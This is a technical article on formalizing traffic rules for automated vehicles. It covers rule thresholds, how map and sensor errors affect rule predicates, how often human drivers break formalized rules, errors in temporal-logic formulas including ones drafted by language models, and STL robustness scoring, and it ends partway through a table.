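The remaining thresholds for the two rule sets appear below, converted to km/h where that is easier to read.

| Words in the rule | Definition in the Munich papers |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same at 30 km/h or less |
| Queue of vehicles | The same at 60 km/h or less |
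| Slightly higher speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Abrupt braking | More than 2 m/s², or 2 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead |
| Driving too slowly | 54 km/h or more below the allowed speed, or below 132 km/h where no limit exists |
| Field of view | 200 m |
| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | 7 m |
| As far left or right as possible | Within 0.1 m of the lane edge or 0.75 m of a neighbouring vehicle |
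| U-turn | More than 90° away from the lane's direction |
| Able to stop at a yellow light | Without braking harder than 4 m/s² |
| Endangering another vehicle | Making it brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m, or crossing its path less than 1 s before or 0.5 s after it |

The StVO requires an emergency lane once vehicles move at walking pace or stand still. R_I4 also requires one in slow-moving traffic, from 30 km/h down, which is stricter than the statute and probably closer to its purpose. ADAC Hessen-Thüringen likewise tells drivers to form the lane early, because cars already standing in a jam can no longer make room. The definition of congestion counts only vehicles ahead, so the first three vehicles in a lane are never in congestion, even when they are standing in a jam. It also ignores the ego vehicle's own speed and its distance from the jam. A car travelling at 100 km/h therefore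 counts as in congestion as soon as three crawling vehicles are anywhere ahead in its lane, and R_I1 then allows it to stop on the open road.

The StVO forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when others are behind them. Under R_G2, only reasons that involve a vehicle ahead in the same lane count. In AG Pfaffenhofen's *Endurteil v. 16.09.2022* (2022), a case before a Bavarian local court, the parties disputed whether a driver had a compelling reason to brake hard in an incident involving a fox. The predicate has no input for a fox, a child or a fallen branch, so it classifies braking for any of them as unnecessary if it exceeds 2 m/s². For yellow lights, the same group expects drivers to brake at up to 4 m/s².

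The printed definition of unnecessary braking also mistakenly joins "the vehicle is decelerating" to the remaining conditions with "implies" instead of "and". Read literally, it classifies any car that isn't decelerating as braking unnecessarily. In the group's own evaluation, almost 95% of vehicles complied, so the software must have used a workable version of the definition.

Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1979), described abrupt braking as braking that starts suddenly and reduces speed especially strongly. The Munich predicate tests only the strength, so a driver who presses the pedal gradually until the car slows at 2.1 m/s² still counts as braking abruptly under it.

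R_G4, the rule against impeding traffic, has a wide tolerance of 54 km/h. A car breaks it below about 78 km/h on a motorway without a speed limit and below 46 km/h under a limit of 100 km/h. Under a limit of 50 km/h, the car can stand still without breaking the rule. The predicate doesn't check whether anyone is behind the car, so a lone car at 70 km/h on a motorway without a speed limit breaks the rule though it impedes nobody.

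Thresholds for similar words can overlap. Section 7(2a) of the StVO allows drivers to pass a slow queue on the right at "slightly" higher speed, while section 5(2) allows overtaking only at "substantially" higher speed. ADAC Hessen-Thüringen cites a court ruling on lorries that sets "substantially" at a difference of 10 km/h or more, and the Munich group sets "slightly" at less than 20 km/h. A driver who is 15 km/h faster meets both definitions. The law does not contradict itself, because the two sections cover different manoeuvres, but the group's advice to define predicates for reuse needs care in this case.

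### What predicates need from map, perception and prediction

Much of the formulas' input comes from a map, so map errors can make the results wrong even when the thresholds are well chosen. CommonRoad divides roads into lanelets, short stretches of lane with a left and a right boundary. The map records each lanelet's type (main carriageway, ramp, shoulder), line markings and speed limit, and any stop line, sign or traffic light that applies to it. If a stop sign is missing from the map, the condition of R-IN1 never comes true, and every car that runs the sign is counted as obeying the rule. The missing sign also raises the approach's priority number from 1 to 3, the value for a road without a sign, which makes the results of the priority rules unreliable.

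A map error can also make lawful driving look unlawful. If roadworks impose a temporary limit of 60 km/h but the map shows no limit, the program uses the suggested speed of 132 km/h instead. On a free road, a car that obeys the real sign then breaks R_G4 because it is 72 km/h below the suggested speed, but a car that passes the workers at 130 km/h breaks no speed rule.

Perception supplies the positions, speeds and headings of other vehicles. In the safe-distance example, if the vehicle ahead drives at 29 m/s and the sensors report 30 m/s, the computed distance is 11.1 m instead of 14.0 m. Small sideways errors matter too, because two vehicles share a lane as soon as both touch it. If a lorry is 5 m ahead in the next lane, driving parallel to the markings and just clear of them, a 10 cm error can place its wheel in the ego vehicle's lane. R_G1 then applies at once, and the cut-in exception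 doesn't, since a cut-in requires a heading towards the ego vehicle's lane.

The program checks R_G1 only against detected vehicles, so it reports no violation for a vehicle that the sensors miss altogether. If the sensors detect a phantom vehicle, the program reports a broken safe distance and the planner brakes to restore it, which seems unnecessary to the driver behind. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that trigger emergency braking with no collision imminent.

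Braking strength is even harder to obtain, because no camera measures how hard the car ahead could brake. Hekmatnejad and colleagues warn that what engineers can prove about a simplified model may not hold for a real vehicle across weather, road and vehicle conditions. They took their test data from CommonRoad recordings, because datasets from automated vehicles usually lack exact data on the surrounding traffic. The Munich motorway evaluation used highD, which was recorded by a drone. Published tests therefore give the predicates better input than a car gets from its own sensors.

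Some predicates also depend on future events. R_I5 forbids moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on the ramp will enter the motorway at some point. The intersection rules depend on which way each vehicle will turn, which the group infers from the lane that the vehicle's trajectory occupies for the longest time. With a recording, the program can look up what happens later, but a moving car has to predict it. If the car expects an oncoming driver to turn off and the driver goes straight, it may turn left into that driver's path even though every predicate indicates that the way is clear.

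Timing errors are less dramatic but probably more common. Suppose another car is 12 m from the point where the paths cross and drives at 10 m/s. It should arrive in 1.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle can cross just ahead of it without violating the 1-second limit for endangering. If the other driver accelerates and arrives after 0.9 seconds, the ego vehicle has broken the priority rule, although the plan complied when the planner chose it. A designer can guard against this by adding a margin to the limit. A half-second margin would have made the ego vehicle wait here, but it would also make it wait in many cases where the other driver doesn't accelerate.

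## How often human drivers break the formalized rules

A program that checks whether automated vehicles follow formalized traffic rules can also check human drivers, and most human drivers fail the check on motorway rules. Maierhofer and colleagues tested more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| R_G1: safe distance | 62.92% |
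| R_G2: no abrupt braking without reason | 94.93% |
| R_G3: speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4: not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| R_I2: not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| R_I1, R_I3, R_I4: stopping, reversing, emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these together | 36.56% |

The group left out R_I5 because the recordings contain no access ramps. Each track lasts only several seconds, and the share of drivers with no violations would almost certainly be smaller over a whole journey.

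The last row also shows that few vehicles broke more than one rule. The percentages of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one, so at most 1.83% broke two or more. This is likely because a driver stuck close behind a slower car can't speed, and a driver with an empty lane ahead has no one to follow too closely.

### Vehicles, moments and cases

Violation rates depend heavily on the denominator. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff applied three of the motorway rules to highD's 110,000 trajectories, evaluated every vehicle five times per second, and reported violations as a share of time steps instead of vehicles. Drivers followed too closely in 11.47% of the steps, exceeded the speed limit in 36.65%, and braked unnecessarily, as defined by a revised version of R_G2, in 0.02%.

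Although 37% of vehicles break the safe-distance rule, violations occur in only 11% of time steps. The two figures are compatible because a vehicle counts as breaking the rule even if it does so only briefly. For example, if ten vehicles each stay in view for ten seconds and four of them follow too closely for three seconds each, 40% of the vehicles break the rule, but only in 12% of the vehicle-seconds.

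By contrast, the speeding figures rise, from 22% of vehicles to almost 37% of time steps. Counting time steps instead of vehicles can't explain the rise, because that would require speeding vehicles to stay in view about twice as long as the others. Speeding cars leave the picture sooner, and lorries above their own limit of 80 km/h stay longer than cars, but hardly twice as long on average. More likely, the 2,500 vehicles in the earlier study came from stretches or hours with less speeding, so neither figure should be taken as representative of German motorways.

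A third way of counting looks only at cases in which the rule applies. At two German intersections from inD, another set of drone recordings, Maierhofer and colleagues found that about 90% of vehicles kept the stop-sign rule R-IN1. Most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign, so they satisfied the rule vacuously. All the violations come from the minority that did pass it:

violation rate at the sign = violation rate overall / share of vehicles that pass the sign

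If 30 of 100 vehicles pass the sign and 10 break the rule, a third of those that had to stop failed to. If only 15 pass it, two thirds failed. Since fewer than half passed the sign, the true violation rate among those that did must be above 20%. Most offenders rolled across the line at low speed, and some stopped on the line or just after it. Almost all vehicles obeyed the rules on priority and left turns, but those figures also include drivers who met no other vehicle and so had no one to give way to.

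The same group also reports that about 18% of simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule. These vehicles had random behaviour, so the figure does not show how often human drivers break the rule.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked 29 motorway scenarios from CommonRoad against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model of careful driving. They concluded that violations are infrequent, at 5.9% of the monitored trajectories. This percentage uses yet another denominator, pairs of cars. A scenario had 48 cars on average, and the program compared each car with about nine neighbours, which makes roughly 12,250 pairs and 722 violations. Those violations could involve as many as half of the 1,392 cars.

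The formula also misses some tailgating. It applies only when a pair of cars goes from a safe distance to a dangerous one, and then requires a proper response, such as firm braking by the car behind. A driver who is already too close when the recording starts, and stays too close, never triggers it. This must happen often, because the trajectories last only 6.8 seconds on average. When the team added a formula for pairs that start out dangerously close, the rate rose to 12.3%.

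### Other roads and other countries

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) provides the largest measurement of distance-keeping, with 14.3 million data points. It scores how closely drivers follow a rule, where 1 means strict compliance, and reports 0.867 for safe distance. More than half of the drivers kept the rule strictly, and most of the others deviated only a little. Some apparent tailgating may come from tracking errors, because the researchers cleaned the data with generic rules and did not correct faults specific to each dataset.

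The dual-carriageway study, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, compares a merging section in Germany with one in China. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. About 1% of the German vehicles and more than 2% of the Chinese ones broke the zipper-merge rule. Chinese drivers also overtook far more often without the required speed advantage of 10 km/h, a figure taken from the German ruling on lorries. The researchers suggest that different regulations, different local ideas of a significant advantage, or different traffic may explain this. If the regulations are the cause, the Chinese drivers did not break the law by overtaking this way, because the formula encodes German law.

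*No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) applies Chinese law to Chinese recordings. Congestion kept many vehicles below the motorway's minimum speed and made it hard for them to keep the required distance. Unless a minimum-speed formula has an exception for traffic jams, every driver stuck in one counts as breaking the rule. The Munich rule R_G4 avoids this by exempting vehicles behind a slow vehicle.

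*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) gives median gaps between 18 and 30 metres for four city datasets, at median speeds of about 6 to 7 m/s, which is roughly three to four seconds of driving. These gaps look generous, but violations happen at the short end of the distribution, which the median does not describe.

### Do drivers break the law, or is the formula too strict?

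Depending on the rule, a high violation rate may mean that drivers ignore the law or that the formula is stricter than the law, at least as courts and police apply it.

Lawbreaking is the better explanation for speed limit violations, because the limit comes from a sign or statute and the designers had little to choose. But R_G3 has no tolerance, so a driver at 121 km/h under a limit of 120 counts the same as one at 160. It also caps speed at 180 km/h to represent the speed at which a car can still stop within its field of view. Someone who drives at 190 km/h on an unrestricted motorway therefore breaks the formula even though no sign forbids it. The StVO does require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, but a fixed cap only roughly approximates that duty.

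Most of the stop-sign violations also look genuine. R-IN1's three-second minimum is stricter than the law, but the Munich group attributes the failures mainly to drivers rolling through without stopping, which the sign plainly forbids.

The rule against unnecessary braking, R_G2, is the clearest case of an overly strict formula. Gressenbuch and Althoff revised it because it was sensitive to the acceleration of the car ahead. If that car accelerates at 1.6 m/s² while the ego vehicle slows gently at 0.5 m/s², the difference is 2.1 m/s², and the original formula classifies the slowing as abrupt. The revised rule always allows braking up to 2 m/s². The original rule was violated by 5% of vehicles. The revised rule is violated in 0.02% of time steps, which means at most 1.5% of vehicles violate it if they stay in view for 15 seconds on average. Even allowing for the different samples, most of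 the vehicles that violated the original rule had probably done nothing wrong.

Compliance with safe-distance rules is harder to judge because the requirements differ so much. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean time gap of 1.42 seconds on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads. At 108 km/h, 1.42 seconds is about 43 metres. A driver keeping that distance behind a car of equal speed easily satisfies R_G1 and stays well above the gap at which fines begin, but falls just short of the German courts' minimum for fast roads.

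Late overtaking may explain why 37% of the vehicles in highD failed such a lenient formula. R_G1 requires much more distance from a driver who is closing in on a slower vehicle, and it applies until the last wheel has left that vehicle's lane, so a driver who pulls out late can break the rule during an ordinary manoeuvre. The results of the two highD studies fit this explanation. If their samples were alike, the vehicles that broke the rule would have been too close for about 31% of their time in view, or around three seconds out of ten. Some German courts excuse shortfalls lasting up to about that long.

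R_G1 is stricter on those drivers than the law as applied, but more lenient than the fine catalogue on drivers who tailgate at a steady speed. The 37% therefore includes drivers whom no court would punish and leaves out some real offenders. It can't be used as an estimate of how many people break section 4 of the StVO, or as an upper or lower bound.

In one busy scenario, Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried nine sets of assumptions about reaction time, acceleration and braking, and the number of RSS violations ranged from 20 to 902 for the same driving. Changing the reaction time alone from 0.5 to 2 seconds, with the other values at their defaults, raised the count from 204 to 606. The violation rate therefore reflects the assumptions at least as much as the drivers. RSS also requires the driver behind to brake at 4 m/s² or more within half a second of the gap becoming dangerous, while many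 people would simply ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow.

### Replayed drives in a rulebook study

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner built around a rulebook with recorded human drives replayed in the same simulator. The comparison used 150 complex scenes of about 19 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains American traffic. An evaluator with 25 rules scored both the planner and the human drives. The human drives complied with the lateral clearance rule in 54.99% of time steps, the lane intrusion rule in 81.04%, and the following distance rule in 85.93%. Their compliance was higher for red lights (97.82%), stop signs (99.07%) and speed limits (99.50%).

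The team warns against reading these figures as absolute safety rates. It attributes the low scores mainly to the evaluator dividing violations by all time steps, not just those in which a rule applies. But dividing by more steps lowers the violation rate, so the low scores must have another cause. If the rule on following distance applied in 40% of the steps, for example, the 14% of steps with a violation would be 35% of the relevant ones.

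The thresholds are a better explanation. The evaluator multiplies some margins by 1.25, which raises the required side clearance to 1.25 metres and the time gap to 2.5 seconds. A car that passes one metre from a row of parked cars breaks the clearance rule the whole way, although people drive like this on narrow streets every day. At 108 km/h, the required time gap is 75 metres, so the average driver, who keeps a gap of 43 metres, would break that rule continuously.

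Even rules with high compliance scores may be too strict. The catalogue defines a stop-sign violation as moving faster than 0.5 m/s within 5 metres of the sign. Taken literally, a driver who brakes normally, waits at the line for three seconds and drives on breaks this rule both when approaching and when leaving. The score is still 99% because few of the time steps are near a stop sign. The speed rule may instead be too lenient. Its limits are estimated from the type of lane, with a tolerance of about 3 km/h, so the 99.50% score may be weak evidence that drivers obeyed the posted signs.

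The replay also distorts the result, because the recorded car repeats its original path while the simulated cars around it react and may end up somewhere else than in the recording. If a simulated car stops closer in front than the real one did, the human driver is blamed for the smaller gap. The paper mentions this as a possible reason why its planner slightly outscored the human drives on following distance and clearance.

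### What this means for policies trained on human driving

Developers often train a driving policy to imitate recorded human drivers, and the policy then copies their violations. On the highD motorways, a faithful imitator would spend over a third of its time above the speed limit. Such violations are a reason to add the formalized rule as a reward or a constraint. Designers should then expect the trained policy to drive differently from the recorded drivers.

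If the formula is too strict, adding it makes a lawful policy worse. A car that insists on a 75-metre gap at 108 km/h leaves room for other drivers to cut in, and has to fall back each time. A policy trained with R_G2 in its original form would learn not to ease off when the car ahead speeds up. The compliance score rises in both situations, so a designer can't tell from the score alone whether the policy has become more lawful or just more cautious. A claim that a policy complies more often than human drivers has the same weakness, unless the drivers really were breaking the rule.

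One remedy is to take the thresholds from human behaviour. *No driver, No Regulation?* does this for terms that Chinese law leaves open, such as the minimum distance to other vehicles when changing lanes. It uses the deceleration of the following drivers, and within a range of 14 to 20 metres, more of them slowed down by less than 0.35 m/s² than by more. This seems sensible for a vague term, because the following driver's reaction shows whether the lane change disturbed anyone. But it also makes the violation rates partly circular, since a threshold set where 95% of drivers comply will make 5% offenders however people drive. For speed limits, the method would count common speeding as compliance.

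A planner that assumes everyone else obeys the rules can end up in a dangerous position when someone doesn't, so Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict violations up to four seconds ahead. Violations were a minority in the data, so the researchers discarded compliant examples until 40% of the training set showed a violation. The networks predicted speeding well, since people who speed tend to keep doing so. They failed to recognize unnecessary braking more than about two seconds ahead. Gressenbuch and Althoff note that such braking, by definition, has no apparent cause to learn from.

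Imitation can also fail for reasons other than copying human violations. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which places planners in simulated scenes built around particular traffic signs, standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Human drivers do far better than that on almost every rule above, although the benchmark's scenes are deliberately difficult and its criterion includes arrival. According to the paper, planners usually learn from expert demonstrations, which teach the rules only implicitly and contain few situations in which a particular rule matters. In the inD recordings, for example, most vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule without ever reaching the sign, so a policy that learned from them would see thousands of compliant drives but very few examples of a driver stopping.

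## How formalized rules go wrong and how errors are found

Specialists wrote the Munich rule on unnecessary braking, but its first version classified ordinary driving as a violation, and its printed definition has an "implies" where an "and" belongs. If a program only uses a faulty formula to check recordings, an odd violation rate may expose the mistake, but if a planner uses it, the mistake affects how the car drives.

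### What can be wrong with a formula

A formula may mean something other than what its author intended. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, formalize the rule that a driver who wants to overtake should signal beforehand for t seconds:

always (overtaking implies P⟨0,t⟩ signalling)

P is defined as "at some past moment within the interval", so a single flash of the indicator just before pulling out satisfies the formula. The sentence requires t seconds of signalling, so the formula needs an operator that means "at every moment within the interval".

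A formula may also omit a case that the law covers. Section 3(1) of the StVO lets motorists drive only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The same team replaced "under control" with a speed below the speed limit, because a program cannot evaluate the original phrase. A car driving at 95 km/h on ice where the limit is 100 km/h satisfies the new version even if the driver cannot keep control, which the statute prohibits.

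A wrong connective can make a rule hold vacuously. One rule in the TR2MTL collection applies "at roundabouts and crossroads". Translating "and" as a logical conjunction makes the rule apply only at places that are both, so every car satisfies it everywhere.

Two correct rules can also conflict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a road where a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The ego vehicle can stay within its lane boundaries or make progress, but not both, although it could do both on a clear road.

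### How well people read and write temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) grew out of a research talk in which a roboticist explained LTL wrongly and the audience, which knew some LTL, missed the error. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then gave students and researchers short tasks about coloured lights on a panel and, later, the parts of a locomotive. Participants either turned an English sentence into a formula or described a formula in English. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar tests for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* with new groups, three of which used LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences such as a recorded drive.

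| Group | Wrong formulas written | Wrong descriptions of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 21% | 16% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| Attendees of an LTLf symposium, 2023 | 34% | 20% |
| Engineering students before any lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
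| The same course after one lecture | 63% | 39% |

The questions differed between groups, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Writing was harder than reading in every group, and formalizing traffic rules requires writing.

The most common mistake in the first study's written formulas was a missing "always" operator. Without it, "red implies not cross" constrains only the first moment of the drive. A car that starts in a parking space, with no light in front of it, satisfies the formula even if it later runs red lights.

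Half of the 2021 students also misread "until", thinking that "x until y" holds even if y never happens. Others thought that x must stop once y begins. Given the rule "stand still until there is a gap", students with the first belief would miss that a car breaks the rule if no gap ever appears. Those with the second would think the car must move off when the gap comes, though the formula lets it stand there indefinitely.

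Another test formula, which could describe a turn indicator, requires that whenever the light is on, it is off one step later and on again two steps later. Eight answers described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies it. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroSTAR* that no finite sequence that begins with the light on can satisfy this pattern. Every flash requires another two steps later, but a recorded drive ends, so only a car that never signals passes.

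People also do poorly at checking finished formulas. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge whether STL formulas guaranteed that a team would win a capture-the-flag game on a grid, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so approving every formula would have scored about 50%.

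Participants wrongly approved formulas more often than they wrongly rejected them. When a formula allowed a loss, they misjudged it more often than not. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree did not significantly help. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, and none had tested that claim on people.

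*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a 2024 follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, required two of its three groups of participants to draw three winning paths that satisfied a formula before approving it, or one losing path that satisfied it before rejecting it. These groups took about twice as long as the control group, but their accuracy of 66% and 67% did not differ significantly from the control group's 62%. Guessing would have given 50%.

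The drawings may explain why the extra work didn't help. On faulty formulas, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that properly satisfied the formula. They could find three good paths and approve the formula without looking for a bad path that it also allowed. One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught.

Halder and colleagues mention these studies but argue that, in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or programs derive them from data. This is a fair objection to the 45% and 65% figures, since most participants were novices with an unfamiliar game and little time. But the researchers in the LTL studies, who were not novices and did not work under those conditions, still got 28% and 34% of their formulas wrong on sentences far shorter than a traffic rule.

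### Translation by language models

Several teams use language models to draft the formulas. The TR2MTL prompt contains an instruction, a template that lists the permitted operators, and two worked examples. Each example splits a rule into phrases, matches the phrases to predicates, and joins the predicates with operators. The model also receives a list of allowed predicates, and a parser checks the grammar of its output. The TR2MTL team ran the model five times on each rule and kept the most frequent answer.

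The test collection held 50 rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 73% correctly with this prompt and 44% when the examples lacked the step-by-step reasoning. None of its errors with the full prompt were grammatical. Most were wrong connectives, including misplaced "implies". The next most common were wrong predicates, such as an invented stop_in_front(ego) where the list had a general predicate for "in front". Only the GPT models correctly used "or" to translate "at roundabouts and crossroads".

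This score measures agreement with the team's own formulas, which have faults. The formula that accepts a single flash of the indicator is one of the prompt's two worked examples, so the model is given a faulty example to follow. The rule about roundabouts and crossroads requires drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists unless sign 205 indicates otherwise. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, so the rule exempts drivers where they are required to give way. Because the error is in the rule's wording, a model that translated it perfectly would reproduce the error.

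Legal text also leaves out things drivers take for granted. The four-stage prompt by Zin and colleagues therefore asks GPT-4.1 to identify who does what, then describe the whole scene in words, then write Prolog. For the solid white line, the description adds that the line separates opposing traffic and that overtaking would mean crossing it. This prompt produced correct translations of 15 of 20 rules, compared with 12 for a prompt with 19 examples. Rewriting the rules in a controlled form of English first, which the TR2MTL team had proposed as an improvement, produced 11. With only 20 rules, these differences are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

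NeuroSTAR uses the fact that a program can compare the meanings of two formulas exactly. The system works in a loop:

1. Two language models, each run at two settings for randomness, write four candidate formulas.
2. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.
3. The program subtracts the automata from one another to find short sequences that some candidates accept and others reject.
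4. Language models judge whether each of these sequences fits the legal text, and the candidates' authors revise their formulas.

The loop stops when enough candidates need few corrections and two of them nearly agree. If all four candidates have the same meaning at the start, the loop stops immediately, even if they share a mistake.

On two benchmarks from which the team had removed ambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR reached 96% and 100%. Ordinary prompting of the same models reached 93% and 97%, so these tests leave little room for improvement. The removed sentences had a kind of ambiguity that also matters for traffic rules. For example, "First signal, then change lane" can forbid any lane change before the signal, or it can require only a signal and a later lane change, even if the car had already changed lanes before signalling.

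Real laws are much harder to formalize than benchmark entries. Entries in one standard benchmark average 9 words, while the 108 sections of Virginia's driving code that the team tested average 273. The four first drafts had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark entries but only 25% of the Virginia sections. The loop converged on 107 sections, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the program produced a shortest sequence that broke the formula, and human raters judged that 89 of these sequences (84%) also broke the law.

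A formula can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose a red-light formula omits the exception for a green arrow. Its shortest violation could be a car crossing on red with no arrow, which is illegal, so the formula passes. A formula that forbids too little can pass the same way. The 84% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of correct translations than to an accuracy, although the raters were told to confirm a violation only when sure and may have rejected a few good formulas. Models stronger than the two in the loop (Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) now exist and would probably do better.

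### Review by lawyers and hand-made scenarios

Lawyers can tell when a formalized rule misreads the statute or omits an exception, for example if it ignores the courts' view that merely passing a car counts as overtaking. They are unlikely to notice a missing "always" in a formula. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes a more readable alternative, a method that rewrites legal text in structured English, then in Boolean logic, and draws the result as a "Lawmap" that engineers and lawyers can both follow. This should help lawyers find missing exceptions, but Boolean logic has no operators for time, such as "always".

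Lawyers could also judge example drives. The NeuroSTAR raters switched to this method because comparing a formula with 273 words of law took too long. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers make better checkers than laypeople or logicians, because lawyers are trained to look for cases that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

An engineer can turn the same idea into a routine test by writing a few driving scenarios with known verdicts and running the formula on them. For a stop sign, these might include a full stop, a rolling stop and a drive past two signs with a stop only at the first. The last would have exposed the flaw in R-IN1. The tests are easy to rerun and catch any mistake that changes the verdict on one of the scenarios, but they miss mistakes that appear only in situations nobody thought to include.

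Simulations can also test several rules together. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) breaks Highway Code rules 170, 182 and 183 into questions about a simulated left turn: whether the car was indicating when it passed a certain point, whether a pedestrian was in the road in front of it, and whether it stayed behind the cyclist. A proof usually covers one property in all the situations its assumptions allow, so separately proven rules may still conflict in a particular scene. A simulation can reveal the conflict if the simulator is accurate enough. Road tests are realistic, but they are too slow and expensive to cover many scenes.

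### Searching for odd trajectories and contradictions

A program can also search for drives that nobody thought of. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which constructs a signal that satisfies a given formula. The user compares the signal with the intended meaning and revises the formula if the two differ. The researchers needed the tool to get their own driving formulas right, even though they have a background in logic.

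For the overtaking rule, such a tool might return a trajectory in which the car flashes its indicator once, but it might also return one in which the car signals properly for ten seconds, which satisfies the formula too and does not reveal the problem. Hurley and colleagues propose generating varied trajectories that barely satisfy a formula, since these are where the wording and the intention are most likely to differ. Drives that satisfy a formula but look wrong expose rules that are too lenient. To find rules that are too strict, the program has to search for violations that look harmless. In both cases a person still has to notice the error.

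Consistency checking needs less human judgement. A satisfiability checker determines whether any signal can satisfy a formula, and the same check can answer other questions. If no signal satisfies a formula's negation, the formula is trivially true, like the one from Virginia. If no signal satisfies a rule's condition, the rule can hold only vacuously. *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved checker for STL and also addresses how to find the smallest group of formulas that causes a contradiction.

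Traffic rules are usually conditional, which weakens the consistency check. "If the light is amber, stop" and "if the light is amber, do not stop" are consistent, because a drive without amber lights satisfies both. To expose the conflict, the engineer has to add the condition that an amber light occurs. Likewise, the checker finds the conflict between staying in lane and making progress only if someone specifies that a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. Halder and colleagues describe listing all such combinations in advance as cumbersome and often intractable, so many planners resolve conflicts while driving.

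### Learning rules from recorded driving

Programs can also derive formulas from recordings, but someone still has to read them. Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula that a lawyer could not match to any section of a traffic code. It sets different conditions depending on whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491.

Recordings are more useful for checking a handwritten formula. If careful drivers keep breaking it in the same situation, it probably lacks an exception. But recordings can't reveal a missing case that never occurs in them, as with the emergency lane in highD, and they make common offences such as speeding look normal.

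## Robustness: scoring how well a rule is kept

To choose between two drives that both break a traffic rule, a planner needs to know how badly each one breaks it. Signal temporal logic (STL) measures this with a number called robustness, which is positive when the rule is kept and negative when it is broken.

### Calculating the score

In STL, a predicate requires some quantity to be at least zero, for example the speed limit minus the speed. The value of that quantity at time t is the predicate's margin, and the margin is its robustness. Longer formulas get their robustness ρ from their parts, by rules that Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out as follows:

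- ρ(not A, t) = −ρ(A, t)
- ρ(A and B, t) = min( ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t) )
- ρ(A or B, t) = max( ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t) )
- ρ(always A, t) = the minimum of ρ(A, t′) over all moments t′ in the operator's interval
- ρ(eventually A, t) = the maximum of ρ(A, t′) over the same moments

An "and" fails as soon as one part fails, so the weakest part sets its score. An "or" needs only one part, so the strongest sets it. "Always" works like a long "and" over moments, and "eventually" like a long "or". Gressenbuch and Althoff rewrite "A implies B" as "not A, or B", which gives:

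ρ(A implies B, t) = max( −ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t) )

An example drive has three time steps and a speed limit of 30 m/s. The distance margin is the gap to the car ahead minus the safe distance.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Always (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 28 | 31 | 29 | |
| Speed margin (m/s) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Distance margin (m) | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |

On this drive, the speed rule scores −1 and the distance rule scores worse, at −4. The formula "always keep the limit and always keep a safe distance" takes the lower score, −4.

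### An odd result for conditional rules

Most traffic rules are implications, and the maximum can produce strange scores for them. The safe-distance rule R_G1 applies only to a vehicle in front, and Gressenbuch and Althoff use the gap as the margin of "in front". Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s in the same lane, so the safe distance is 11.1 m. Leaving aside the lane condition and the cut-in exception, the score at each moment is the larger of −d and d − 11.1, where d is the gap in metres.

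| Gap (m) | Minus the "in front" margin | Distance margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 8 | −8 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −6.1 | −5 |
| 2 | −2 | −9.1 | −2 |

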